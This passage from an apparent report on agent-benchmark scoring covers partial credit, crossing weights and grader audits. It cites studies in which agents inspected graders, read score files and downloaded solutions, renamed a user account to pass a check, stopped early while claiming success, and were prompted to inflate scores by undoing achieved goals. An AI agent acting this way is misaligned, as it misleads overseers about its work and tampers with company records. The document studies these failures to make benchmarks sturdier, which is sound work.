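Graders can also give credit for the appearance of work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own benchmark, in which agents extract trade records from an unreliable data service. Its scoring program awarded points in six categories, including correctness, completeness and robustness, but never compared the submitted records with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues gave it three prepared submissions:

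| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| An empty data file with a well-formed description and log | 0.648 |
| Invented records with a consistent description | 0.987 |
| The correct records | 0.987 |

The program scored "correctness" by checking whether the number of records matched the number the agent reported. It gave points for "robustness" if the agent logged a retry, whether or not the agent recovered any data. Contradicting the description of a correct set of records lowered the score by 0.398 points, while inventing the records didn't lower it at all.

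Changing the weight on completion could not separate the second and third submissions, because the program gave both the same score. Zhang and colleagues instead compared each submission with the true records. They also removed software that had been handling retries and duplicates for the models. Eight models that had been indistinguishable then scored from 0 to 0.974.

*CogArena* (2026), which has agents take part in behavioural experiments, tests for this problem with a script that presses random valid keys. Over 100 sessions, the script averaged a composite score of 31.31. It earned full marks on the first of three levels because it always reached the end of the experiment. After an earlier run showed that random answers passed four checks too easily, the designers tightened two, replaced one and dropped one.

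A random agent's score is a baseline for interpreting the other results. If a benchmark has a maximum score of 1 and a random agent scores b, an agent that scores S has earned (S − b) / (1 − b) of the range above the baseline. For example, if b = 0.30, a score of 0.44 is only a fifth of the way from random behaviour to a perfect score.

#### Judging models and empty work

A language model acting as a judge may also give credit for work the agent didn't do. In pilot experiments for *OmniStepBench* (2026), the judge gave points to empty outputs and to runs with no substantive actions. The benchmark now uses fixed rules to flag suspicious scores and sends them to a second judge from a different model family. If the second judge finds the score unsupported, the task scores zero.

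*BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing biological images, tests its graders with an empty folder and with a report that describes a complete analysis but has no output files. Both receive an outcome score of zero on every task. The second test is especially useful when a judge reads an agent's report, because writing a convincing description takes much less work than doing the analysis. *BIABench* also confirms that the correct answers score about 1, which rules out a grader that rejects everything.

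### Pass rates along a task

Running trivial agents shows how many points a benchmark awards for no work. A designer has to compare pass rates across checkpoints to see whether real agents earn most of their points on easy steps.

Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, examined in general terms whether an agent can score well on the DeepRed benchmark without finishing its tasks. DeepRed consists of capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which an agent breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. Each challenge has checkpoints that follow a published solution from start to finish, and an agent's score is the share of checkpoints it passes. Ten models each attempted ten challenges three times, with a limit of 60 steps per run.

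The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached an average of 35% of the checkpoints, and the weakest reached 5%. Many agents did well early on, when looking for services and hidden pages, but failed at later stages that required planning or an unusual method of attack. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, some repeated failing commands or started over, and others searched for the flag without first getting the necessary access.

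This supports the concern that partial credit comes mainly from early work. But Al-Kaswan and colleagues report scores by model and challenge, not by checkpoint, so the results don't show how steeply pass rates fell from one checkpoint to the next. A score of 35% also doesn't mean an agent had done a third of the work needed to reach the flag, since the remaining checkpoints were probably harder.

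*FeatureArc* (2026) reports results on coding tasks in which agents extend a feature over several stages. Across all agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage, but only 28.5% completed the whole feature. Ranking agents by their first-stage results gave much the same order as ranking them by full completion, with a rank correlation of 0.87. First-stage results were therefore a reasonable guide to which agent was better, but greatly overstated how often an agent would finish.

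*FeatureArc* also provides evidence that make-good credit is risky. Of the 273 runs that passed the last stage's own tests, 69 (25.3%) failed the tests for the complete feature, so giving full credit for passing the last stage would be wrong in about a quarter of those runs.

#### Different types of checkpoint in InfraBench

In *InfraBench*, Gao and colleagues group checks by what the agent was supposed to achieve.

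| Type of check | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: the service works again | 1,276 | 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability: the repair lasts, for example after a restart | 131 | 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup: no leftover files, settings or incident markers | 189 | 486 | 38.9% |

The three stages use different checks from different mixes of tasks, so the table doesn't show the same runs at each stage. The cleanup result comes from only two tasks. Agents passed 188 of 432 cleanup checks (44%) on one and 1 of 54 (2%) on the other, the task with the incident marker described earlier.

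Functional checks make up 68% of the checks in the table. If every check were worth equal points, an agent that passed all the functional checks and no others would earn 68% of the available points. Gao and colleagues weight checks by difficulty, which reduces that share.

Cleanup probably takes less skill than the repair, so agents that skipped it were not necessarily choosing the easy work. Gao and colleagues attribute the common failures to agents stopping when they saw a sign of success, such as a healthy status report, without checking what else they were required to do. Missing cleanup affected all 18 configurations, including the strongest.

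#### When the last step is the only failure

In some benchmarks, agents do nearly all the work and fail at the end. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests long sequences of connected software operations. In 169 runs (77%) from a set of 219 failed runs, the agent left the system in the correct state but submitted an answer that the grader rejected. Some of the rejected answers had a wrong value or a missing field. Of the 169 runs, 167 came from two of the benchmark's simulated environments, so the problem is probably specific to certain tasks rather than a general weakness.

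A large gap between progress and completion can arise even when every checkpoint is equally difficult, so it doesn't show that agents are collecting easy points. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checkpoints has only a 54% chance of passing them all. With 15 checkpoints and an 80% chance at each, the agent would average 80% progress but complete only 3.5% of the tasks. A designer needs pass rates for each checkpoint to tell this agent from one that passes the early steps and then fails.

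### Different behaviour behind the same score

Agents can earn the same points by making real progress, by stopping early or by passing a check without doing the work behind it. The three invented runs of the tax-form task below show how this could happen. They assume that the evaluator gives no partial credit for the form and checks only the name of the person the agent contacts.

| What the agent does | Points | Combined score |
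|---|---|---|
| Asks the finance director and answers 15 of the 16 questions correctly | 3 of 8 | 0.19 |
| Asks the finance director, then stops | 3 of 8 | 0.19 |
| Gives another user the finance director's name, messages that user, then stops | 3 of 8 | 0.19 |

A developer would want to know which of these happened, because the first agent may need a small correction, the second needs to keep working, and the third has interfered with the company's records.

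#### Failure after real progress

In Shi and colleagues' work, an agent earned 80% of a task's points but entered a wrong date. It noticed the mistake and tried to fix it, but moved on without checking whether the fix worked. The score reflects useful work, and the remaining problem is specific.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* gives broader evidence of real progress. Claude Opus 5.5 scored at least 0.4 in 83% of its runs but earned full marks in only 26.6%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 78% and 23.4%. An untouched project scores zero on every task, so the agents must have made changes that raised the score. If untouched projects also earned points, these results would be much harder to interpret.

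#### Stopping early

In one of TheAgentCompany's tasks, an agent asked a simulated colleague, Alex, who it should meet next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent never contacted her and considered the task finished. Xu and colleagues attribute this to poor social understanding.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, found that this kind of failure was common. Only 3% of the runs that ended early contained no operation at all. The agents typically began the case but stopped before completing it, and they often reported that it was complete. More time would probably not help agents that stop voluntarily, though it might help those that reach the action limit.

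Many of these agents may have stopped because they hadn't identified the remaining steps. Gemini Flash's strict pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% when it was given a verified route through the case, and Muse Spark's rose from 44.0% to 97.2%. The route would probably have helped much less if the agents had simply tended to quit early.

Stopping early can also be sensible. Xu and colleagues observed that GPT-4o seemed better than Llama 3.1 405B at giving up on tasks beyond its ability. GPT-4o averaged 14.6 steps per task, compared with 23.0 for Llama, cost less than half as much, and had the higher combined score. A user might prefer an agent that stops and admits failure to one that spends more money without getting any further, but neither half of the combined score gives credit for admitting failure.

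To identify early stopping, a developer can check three things that the score doesn't include: whether the run reached its time or action limit, what the agent did last, and whether its final message claimed success.

#### Passing a check without doing the work

TheAgentCompany reports an example of the third kind of behaviour. An agent needed to ask a particular colleague a question but couldn't find them in the company's chat system, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. Xu and colleagues describe this as a fake shortcut that skipped the hard part of the task.

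The paper doesn't say whether the agent earned points for renaming the account. The agent would pass a check that looked only for a message to someone with the right name, but fail one that used the account's permanent identifier. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers includes a more general safeguard, checking parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to change. Here, comparing the user list before and after the run would reveal the new name, and the designer could then apply a gate or a cap.

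An inefficient run can still finish the task. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 coding runs that passed their tests and classified 122 (10.7%) as "lucky passes", in which the agent repeated failed attempts, undid its own progress or skipped verification before reaching a working result. Developers may have good reason to distrust such an agent on a new task, but its code did pass, whereas the agent that renamed a user never spoke to the right person.

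### Evidence of deliberate point-collecting

There appears to be no documented case of an agent that, unprompted, chose easy checkpoints to raise its score and deliberately abandoned the rest of the task. There is evidence that agents sometimes look for ways around the grading, and that they can inflate partial scores when told to.

Gao and colleagues reviewed 16,511 commands in the action logs of 515 *InfraBench* runs and flagged 27 as risky. Of these, 22 were attempts to inspect the grading system. In most of these attempts, the agent listed the grader's folders or collected its tests. One agent ran the grading script and read the files that stored its score, and another downloaded the published solution twice. Nineteen of the 22 attempts were on a single database task, and the review may have missed other attempts. These agents were looking for information about the grade or the answer,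 which is different from completing the easiest checkpoints and stopping.

*PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) tested deliberate score inflation under controlled conditions. Each task had three to five goals that were either met or unmet at the end of a run, such as a record having the right value. The researchers started with an honest, partly finished run. They then prompted a language model to find another sequence of actions that would score higher while meeting exactly the same goals, so any difference in score was undeserved.

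The model found matching runs for 15 of the 18 test tasks. An evaluator that recorded the highest progress reached during a run scored these runs an average of 0.252 higher than the honest runs, because the model could satisfy a goal, gain credit and then undo the work. Evaluators that scored only the final state gave no extra credit, as the design guaranteed. A judging model scored the same runs 0.022 higher, and the difference was 0.069 when the attacks targeted that judge.

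Suppose an agent briefly satisfies every goal, then undoes half of them. If the evaluator scores the best state reached during the run, the agent gets 1 under TheAgentCompany's formula. An agent that reaches the same final state without ever satisfying every goal gets 0.25. A completion bonus would increase the reward for this trick. Checkpoints for lasting results should therefore use the final state, while an action log is suitable for actions that leave no lasting result, such as opening a page.

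*PartHackBench* makes no claim about how often agents would do this on their own. It could be hard to recognise, because an agent that collected a few easy points and quit would leave much the same log as one that mistakenly thought it had finished. Many agents also lack the information to plan it. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows*, for example, doesn't show agents the checkpoints, though an agent may guess some of them from the instructions.

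A designer could test whether an agent deliberately collects partial credit by running the same tasks with and without the point values in the instructions. If the agent did more of the easy steps and finished fewer tasks when it could see the values, that would be evidence that it was responding to the points. An agent that never sees the values could still learn the same habit if developers trained it on partial credit.

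## Checking whether the weights change the ranking

TheAgentCompany gives full completion a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0.3 or 0.8 would be about as easy to defend, and might rank a different model first. Anyone who has both P and F for each model can check this with a line of arithmetic.

### The crossing weight

The difference between the combined scores of two models, A and B, is:

S_A − S_B = (1 − w) × (P_A − P_B) + w × (F_A − F_B)

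This is a weighted average of A's lead on progress and its lead on completion. If A leads on both, the average is positive for every completion weight w from 0 to 1, so A always ranks above B.

The order can reverse only if the leads are split. Suppose A leads on completion by ΔF and B leads on progress by ΔP. The difference is then w × ΔF − (1 − w) × ΔP, which is zero at the crossing weight:

w* = ΔP / (ΔP + ΔF)

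B ranks first when w is below w*, and A ranks first when w is above it. For example, if A has F = 30% and P = 50%, and B has F = 25% and P = 60%, then w* = 10/(10 + 5) = 0.67. B leads by 42.5 to 40 at w = 0.5, and A leads by 34 to 32 at w = 0.8. At TheAgentCompany's weight of 0.5, the model with the larger lead ranks first, which here is B because it leads by 10 points on P while A leads by 5 on F.

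Split leads are fairly rare because finished tasks count towards both P and F. The formula can also be written as S = F + (1 − w) × (P − F), where P − F is the credit from unfinished tasks, so the weight only sets how much of that credit counts. To overtake A, B has to make up for finishing fewer tasks by getting much further on the ones it fails.

### Reversals on Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects professional tasks that experts had already completed in their own work, from parsing company accounts to laying out circuit boards. Most tasks combine a gate with a measure of quality, so the mean score is a progress fraction that the gates have already lowered. The leaderboard for the current version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, covers 122 public tasks and lists both the pass rate and the mean score.

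On 23 November 2026 it listed 15 configurations, which form 105 pairs. The two measures order five of these pairs differently. The figures in brackets are F and P, in per cent.

| Ahead on completion | Ahead on progress | Completion lead | Progress lead | w* | Ahead at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (30.3, 48.4) | MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Codex (29.5, 58.9) | 0.8 | 10.5 | 0.93 | MiniMax |
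| GPT-5.6 Sol (30.3, 48.4) | MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Claude Code (29.5, 57.9) | 0.8 | 9.5 | 0.92 | MiniMax |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (43.4, 71.6) | GPT-6 Astra (42.6, 73.1) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.65 | GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (30.3, 48.4) | GLM 5.3 (26.2, 54.4) | 4.1 | 6.0 | 0.59 | GLM 5.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (41.8, 69.8) | Hunyuan Hy4 (41.0, 70.3) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.38 | GPT-6.1 Terra |

GPT-5.6 Sol is in three of the five pairs. It ranks 11th by completion but would rank 14th under a 50/50 formula. On the tasks it didn't finish, it earned an average of 26% of the credit, compared with 38% for GLM and 42% for MiniMax in Codex. Sol also ran in Codex, so the harness can't explain the gap between Sol and MiniMax in Codex.

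Someone who can use only finished work has some reason to prefer Sol to GLM, since Sol completed 37 tasks and GLM completed 32. There is hardly any reason to prefer Sol to MiniMax, which completed 36 and made much more partial progress on the rest. The crossing weight is 0.93, so Sol ranks first only if partial progress counts for almost nothing.

The ranking can change only at a crossing weight, so the five values in the table account for every possible order. The order at w = 0.5 holds for any weight between 0.38 and 0.59. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the other 14 configurations on both full completion (45.9%) and partial progress (77.4%), so it ranks first at any weight. Newer models have since overtaken it on completion. By 5 December, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest pass rate, 47.5%, according to a summary on Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* page.

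A crossing weight also depends on the set of tasks. In Sun and colleagues' original results, GPT-5.5 completed more of the 67 easiest tasks in Codex than in ALE-Claw, the benchmark's own harness (38.1% against 32.8%), but had a lower mean score (64.7% against 67.4%), which gives a crossing weight of 0.34. On the 55 tasks in the middle tier, ALE-Claw was ahead on both measures, so it ranks higher at every weight.

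### Crossings on other benchmarks

The table below gives five examples from other benchmarks. The progress figures include each benchmark's own gates, caps or difficulty weights, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Benchmark | Ahead on completion | Ahead on progress | Completion lead | Progress lead | w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-World, single assignment | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | 3.5 | 7.5 | 0.68 |
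| Bank-World, simulated manager | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon | 6.0 | 7.1 | 0.54 |
| InfraBench | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.51 |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| OSWORLD 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 0.10 |

#### InfraBench

Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 change order just above TheAgentCompany's weight of w = 0.5. Opus leads by about 0.06 of a percentage point at that weight, but Kimi leads at w = 0.52. Gao and colleagues gave each configuration 36 attempts, of which Kimi completed 24 and Opus completed 23.

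This near-tie depends on a single task, which involves setting up Ceph, a distributed storage system. Opus averaged full marks on it and Kimi averaged 0.11. Without that task, Kimi leads on progress by about 83% to 78% and on completion by 73% to 61%, so no weight would put Opus first.

The 18 configurations form 153 pairs, and the leads are split in seven. In six of those seven, the completion lead is one attempt.

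#### Bank-World

GPT-6.1 Sol rarely earned partial credit. Of its 200 attempts at tasks with a simulated manager, 85 earned full marks, 112 earned zero and three fell in between. Gemini 4 Argon had 73 with full marks, 96 with zero and 31 in between. The completion weight determines how much those 31 attempts count. With a weight of 0.5, Gemini is ahead by about half a percentage point.

#### OSWORLD 2.0

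When both models could take several actions per step, Claude Opus 4.7 had a progress fraction of 48.9% and GPT-5.5 had 49.5%, but Opus completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Ranking by progress alone would put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead even though Opus completed 40% more tasks, while almost any bonus for completion would put Opus ahead.

*OSWORLD 2.0* found the same pattern among strong agents in general. Using about six times as many output tokens raised progress by only about five points, while completion rose from about 13% to 20%.

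On this benchmark, the step limit can affect the ranking more than the weight w does, and varying w would not reveal that effect. When Opus 4.7 takes one action per step and the limit is 500 steps, it leads GPT-5.5 slightly on completion (13.9% to 13.0%) and trails slightly on progress (49.1% to 49.5%). With a limit of 150 steps, the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard has GPT-5.5 far ahead on both completion (13.0% to 4.6%) and progress (46.7% to 20.3%).

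### Rankings that hardly move

TheAgentCompany's own results are much more stable. The 13 models in the table of recovered progress fractions form 78 pairs, and only one pair has different leaders on completion and progress. In that pair, Qwen 2.5 72B completed more tasks, but OWL with GPT-4o and o3-mini made 0.1 points more progress, a lead smaller than the rounding error. The pair's crossing weight is about 0.06. Using the higher OWL score from Xu and colleagues' main table raises it to 0.29, which is still below 0.5. The combined score therefore ranks the models in the same order as completion, except that it breaks a tie between Amazon Nova Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

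The models in that table differ widely in ability, which probably explains why the ranking is stable. A much better agent usually finishes more tasks and gets further on the rest. Most reversals on the newer leaderboards are between models that are close on at least one measure.

#### Removing caps and gates

Vrdoljak and colleagues tested how removing the caps and gates would affect ExpertCrowd-SWE's scores. The largest change was 3.7 points, for Claude Opus 5.5. They conclude that the ranking would stay the same.

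Their own figures contradict this for the bottom three models. Adding back the points that each model lost gives the following scores:

| Model | Published score | Points lost to caps and gates | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 3.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 2.9 | 66.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 2.4 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 1.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | 1.2 | 34.7 |
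| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 2.9 | 35.1 |

Grok 4.6 would rise from seventh to fifth, while the top four would keep their places. "No rank changes" is therefore too strong, although the change at the bottom is little evidence of a difference in ability, because the benchmark can't reliably separate those three models under either rule.

#### Changing the definition of completion

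Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE in both mean score and the share of runs with full marks, so it ranks first at any completion weight. A stricter definition of completion can change the ranking. Each model attempted each of the 100 tasks five times, and Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus. If F counts only those tasks, Astra leads by 6 points on completion and Opus leads by 3.6 points on progress. The two models then tie at a completion weight of 0.38, so a 50/50 formula would put Astra first.

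If F instead counts tasks that a model completed at least once, Opus leads 47 to 36. A developer who can generate several attempts and check them might prefer that definition. It makes sense to define F before arguing about its weight.

### Separating weak models

Partial credit spreads out the scores of ExpertCrowd-SWE's four weakest models, which are close together on full completion. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' statistical tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash led Qwen 3.8 Max by 6.5 points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 11.0, so it was very likely ahead. Every comparison among Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had an interval that included zero. Partial credit therefore separated Gemini from the other three models but did not reliably rank those three.

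A moderate completion bonus preserves this information. If F is close to zero for every model, S is roughly (1 − w) × P. With w = 0.5, the gaps between models and the uncertainty around them both halve, so Gemini still stands out. The information disappears only as w approaches 1.

The bigger problem is that a few lucky completions can outweigh a more consistent lead in progress. DeepSeek completed the task in 15 of its 500 runs and Qwen in five. Those ten extra completions put DeepSeek ahead at w = 0.5, although Qwen scored higher on 64 of the 100 tasks and DeepSeek on 32.

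An even smaller difference decides some comparisons in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam. That tier has 38 tasks, so completing one adds 2.6 points to F. GPT-5.5 completed one task in the Cursor harness and none in Codex, while its mean scores were 10.7% in Cursor and 11.2% in Codex. The crossing weight is 0.16, so that one task is enough to put Cursor first under a 50/50 formula.

When progress and completion each have a weight of 0.5, the measure that varies more among the models has more influence on the ranking. Among the four weak ExpertCrowd-SWE models, progress spans 7.8 points and completion 2.8, so progress mostly determines the order. Among the three OSWORLD 2.0 configurations that could take several actions per step, progress spans 5.9 points and completion 7.6, so completion has more influence. A designer who wants completion to matter for weak agents may need easier tasks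 rather than a larger w.

### Deciding whether a lead is real

A crossing weight is a ratio of two leads, and both leads are estimates. If either is mostly chance, so is the crossing weight.

One task is worth 0.8 points on a benchmark of 122 tasks. In four of the five split pairs on Agents' Last Exam v1.1, the completion lead is one task. If Claude Opus 5.5 had finished one more task, its crossing weight with GPT-6 Astra would have dropped from 0.65 to 0.48 or lower, and Opus would have led under a 50/50 formula.

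GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of five tasks over GLM 5.3 is better evidence, but it is still weak. In the most favourable case for Sol, it finished every task GLM finished, plus five others. Even then, a sign test gives a probability of about 6% that two equally good models would split those five tasks 5–0 by chance. GLM's lead at w = 0.5 isn't secure either, because it is just under one point and Sol would move ahead by finishing two or three more tasks.

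#### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

Rerunning the agents shows how much their scores vary on the same tasks, but not how much the scores would change with a different, equally reasonable set of tasks, which is often the larger source of uncertainty. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the 95% intervals extend 0.4 to 1.9 points either side of the score for variation between runs, and 3.3 to 5.5 points for the choice of tasks. A leaderboard that publishes only the intervals for variation between runs makes its ranking look more certain than it is.

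Comparing two models task by task is more precise than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5 ± 3.7 on ExpertCrowd-SWE and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0 ± 4.3. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference on shared tasks runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, which excludes zero. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 9.7, so their order is uncertain.

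With few tasks, the uncertainty can be larger than most of the gaps on the leaderboard. In Gao and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.8 averages about 3 points more than Kimi K3 on progress across tasks, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points. The crossing weight of 0.51 could therefore easily have been almost any other value, or there could have been no crossing.

The same caution applies when a benchmark has many more items. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored models on 615 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Fable 5 under standard scoring (88.4% to 88.0%) but trailed when only complete answers counted (49.6% to 50.9%). The crossing weight would be 0.24. However, the intervals overlap heavily on both measures, so these scores give no good reason to prefer either model.

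Undocumented differences between runs can be larger still. The *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard of 5 December lists Claude Opus 5 twice at its highest effort setting with the same kind of tool use. One row has 44.3% completion and 77.7% progress, and the other has 31.4% and 68.3%. Muse Spark 1.3, at 39.3% and 69.6%, scores below the first row and above the second on both measures. A crossing weight calculated from either Claude row means very little until the leaderboard explains the difference.

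#### Uncertainty from the judge

Rupawalla had two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, grade the same *Bank-World* attempts. On the tasks with a simulated manager, they agreed on 96.4% of the criteria that needed a judge, but the few disagreements were enough to change which model had the highest mean progress score. Opus led Gemini 4 Argon by 0.538 to 0.510 with Sol as the judge, and Gemini led narrowly, by 0.571 to 0.566, when Opus was the judge.

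Opus had the highest completion rate under both judges. If its completion lead over Gemini stayed near the 7.5 points it had under Sol's grading, changing the judge would create a crossing weight of about 0.06, so Opus would still come first under any formula with a substantial completion bonus.

The instructions given to a judge can also change the size of a lead without changing the order. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had a judging model grade the same runs by two web agents, one based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. When they asked the judge whether each run had probably succeeded, the Claude agent led by 8.33 points. When they asked whether the record supported success, its lead fell to 1.33 points.

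That affects a crossing weight even though Claude ranked first both times. If Qwen had led by 3 points on progress, the crossing weight would have been 0.26 under the first question and 0.69 under the second. A 50/50 formula would then have ranked Claude first in one case and Qwen first in the other, using the same runs.

Making two agents' scores more accurate can make the measured gap between them less accurate. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the judge underestimated Qwen's success rate by 6.50 points and Claude's by 5.83, so the gap was wrong by only 0.67 points. After a correction to each score, Qwen's was 1.52 points too low and Claude's was 5.37 points too high. Both scores were closer to the truth, but the gap was now wrong by 6.89 points.

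Wang and colleagues recommend estimating the lead directly. A designer picks a random sample of tasks, has people grade both agents' runs on them, and then adjusts for an unrepresentative sample:

estimated lead = lead in human grades on the sample + β × (judge's lead on all tasks − judge's lead on the sample)

The designer fits β from the sampled tasks, and β is larger when the judge's verdicts follow the human grades closely from task to task. With 50 tasks graded for both agents, this method had a lower average error than using the human grades alone.

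### Running and reporting a sensitivity check

A composite indicator is a single number that combines several measures, such as an index that ranks countries by health, income and education. The combined score S is a simple case. Several recent AI benchmark papers report tests of how much their composite scores depend on the weights, and the same methods also apply to checkpoint scores.

#### Recomputing the scores

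A weighted sum can be recomputed from published averages without rerunning or regrading the agents. *StoreBench* (2026), in which agents operate a simulated online shop, weights business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1. It recalculated the scores of seven models with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and again with business results alone. The top four models and the bottom one kept their places each time. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, fifth and sixth under the original weights, swapped places when reliability counted for more.

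Comparing the rankings under three sets of weights shows that a swap happened, but not at which weights. Since the scores change linearly between two sets of weights, interpolating the published figures gives a crossing at roughly 0.59, 0.31 and 0.10. S has only two parts, so calculating the crossing weights locates every swap exactly, without testing a selection of values.

With more parts, there are too many combinations of weights to list, so a designer can draw weights at random and count how often the result changes. *BenchScope* (2026) did this for a composite of six language-model benchmarks covering 4,576 models. The top model changed in 12% of draws when the weights were close to equal, 19% when they varied moderately, and 63% when they varied extremely.

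#### Measuring the change in order

Kendall's τ is a common measure of how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of agents in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, removed each of its nine measures in turn and reranked 13 models. The lowest τ was 0.974, which corresponds to one reversed pair out of 78.

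Rankings can be much less stable than that. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) recalculated the scores of 11 teams in an agent competition under a range of settings and found an average τ of 0.61. The main cause was a component on a different scale from the others, because it had almost no effect on the score with a small multiplier and dominated it with a large one. The paper recommends putting all components on a common scale first. P and F are already on the same scale, though they may still vary by different amounts.

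Even when τ is high, a ranking can change in ways that matter to readers. In *BenchScope*, removing one of the six benchmarks gave a τ of 0.946, but the first-ranked model fell to fourth. On Agents' Last Exam v1.1, the rankings by completion and by a 50/50 formula have a τ of about 0.91, but GPT-5.6 Sol drops three places. A designer should report which models move as well as τ.

#### Testing other choices

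Other choices may affect the ranking more than the weights do. In *CogArena*, the same model came first under every set of weights, but second to fourth place depended on which sessions the average included. *BenchScope* found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than their weights did. For checkpoint scores, the comparable choices include the definition of completion, the caps and gates, the judge, and the step limit.

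A designer should also fix w before seeing the results. Anyone who knew that the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 cross at w = 0.59 could decide which model ranks higher by setting w to 0.55 or 0.65, and either value would look reasonable to a reader who saw only the final ranking.

#### Reporting what holds

*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how far language models adapt their tone to a prompt, is a good example of how to report this check. It recalculated its ranking under several rules and listed which results stayed the same. The top four and bottom two models stayed in those groups under every rule, while the models in fifth and sixth place swapped under several.

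A similar statement for Agents' Last Exam v1.1, as of 23 November, would be that Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first at every completion weight, the order at w = 0.5 holds from 0.38 to 0.59, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks anywhere from 11th to 14th. It should also include the fact that four of the five possible swaps in rank depend on one task.

A designer can account for uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates S for both models. Over thousands of draws, the share in which A leads shows how secure its lead is at the chosen weight. If agents attempted each task several times, each draw should keep a task's attempts together, as Rupawalla's analysis of *Bank-World* does. An interval for the difference in S is easier to interpret than one for the crossing weight w*, which can jump or disappear whenever a small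 lead changes sign.

Readers can calculate a crossing weight from each model's averages on the two measures, but they need both measures for every task to repeat the full analysis. The research group Epoch AI, for example, charts only the completion rate for *OSWORLD 2.0* but includes the progress fraction in its data export. A table of P and F for each model on each task would also let readers test whether the lead is larger than chance.

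## What the formula rewards when agents are trained or selected on it

A scoring formula applied after a run directly affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent knows the formula or developers trained the agent on it. Otherwise, an agent that sees only the task instruction will do the same work whether the completion weight is 0.2 or 0.8.

The formula can still influence developers, who choose models, write prompts, set step limits and decide when an agent should give up. If they keep whichever version scores highest, they will end up with an agent that suits the formula. Software can have a similar effect. For example, Inspect's version of TheAgentCompany uses the pass/fail result to decide whether an agent tries again. The calculations below therefore apply both to an agent that tries to maximise its score and to a developer who selects agents by average score.

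### Stopping or going on

Suppose an agent has earned 60% of the points on a task, about the average for failed runs in *Act As a Real Researcher*. If it stops, it keeps its progress of 0.6. If it goes on, it either finishes the task or breaks some of its earlier work and ends with 0.3.

If the chance of finishing is q, the average scores are:

- stopping: (1 − w) × 0.6
- going on: q + (1 − q) × (1 − w) × 0.3

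| Completion weight (w) | Score for stopping | Score for going on and failing | Going on pays if the chance of finishing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (progress only) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 0.5 (TheAgentCompany) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1 (completion only) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In general, if the agent's progress is p now and would be r after a failure, the break-even chance is:

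q* = (1 − w)(p − r) / (1 − (1 − w) × r)

The completion weight matters here only because failing loses progress. If the agent would still have 0.6 after failing, then r = p and the break-even chance is zero at every completion weight. An agent that can't damage its earlier work and isn't penalized for extra steps should keep trying even without a completion bonus.

When failure loses progress, the right break-even chance depends on what the partial work is worth to the user. If the agent risks unfinished work, a user who planned to finish the job by hand may lose a lot, while one who can use only a finished result loses nothing. Suppose a developer compares two prompts on 100 tasks like this one, each with a 20% chance of success.

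| Prompt | Tasks finished | Progress fraction | Combined score (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when unsure | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
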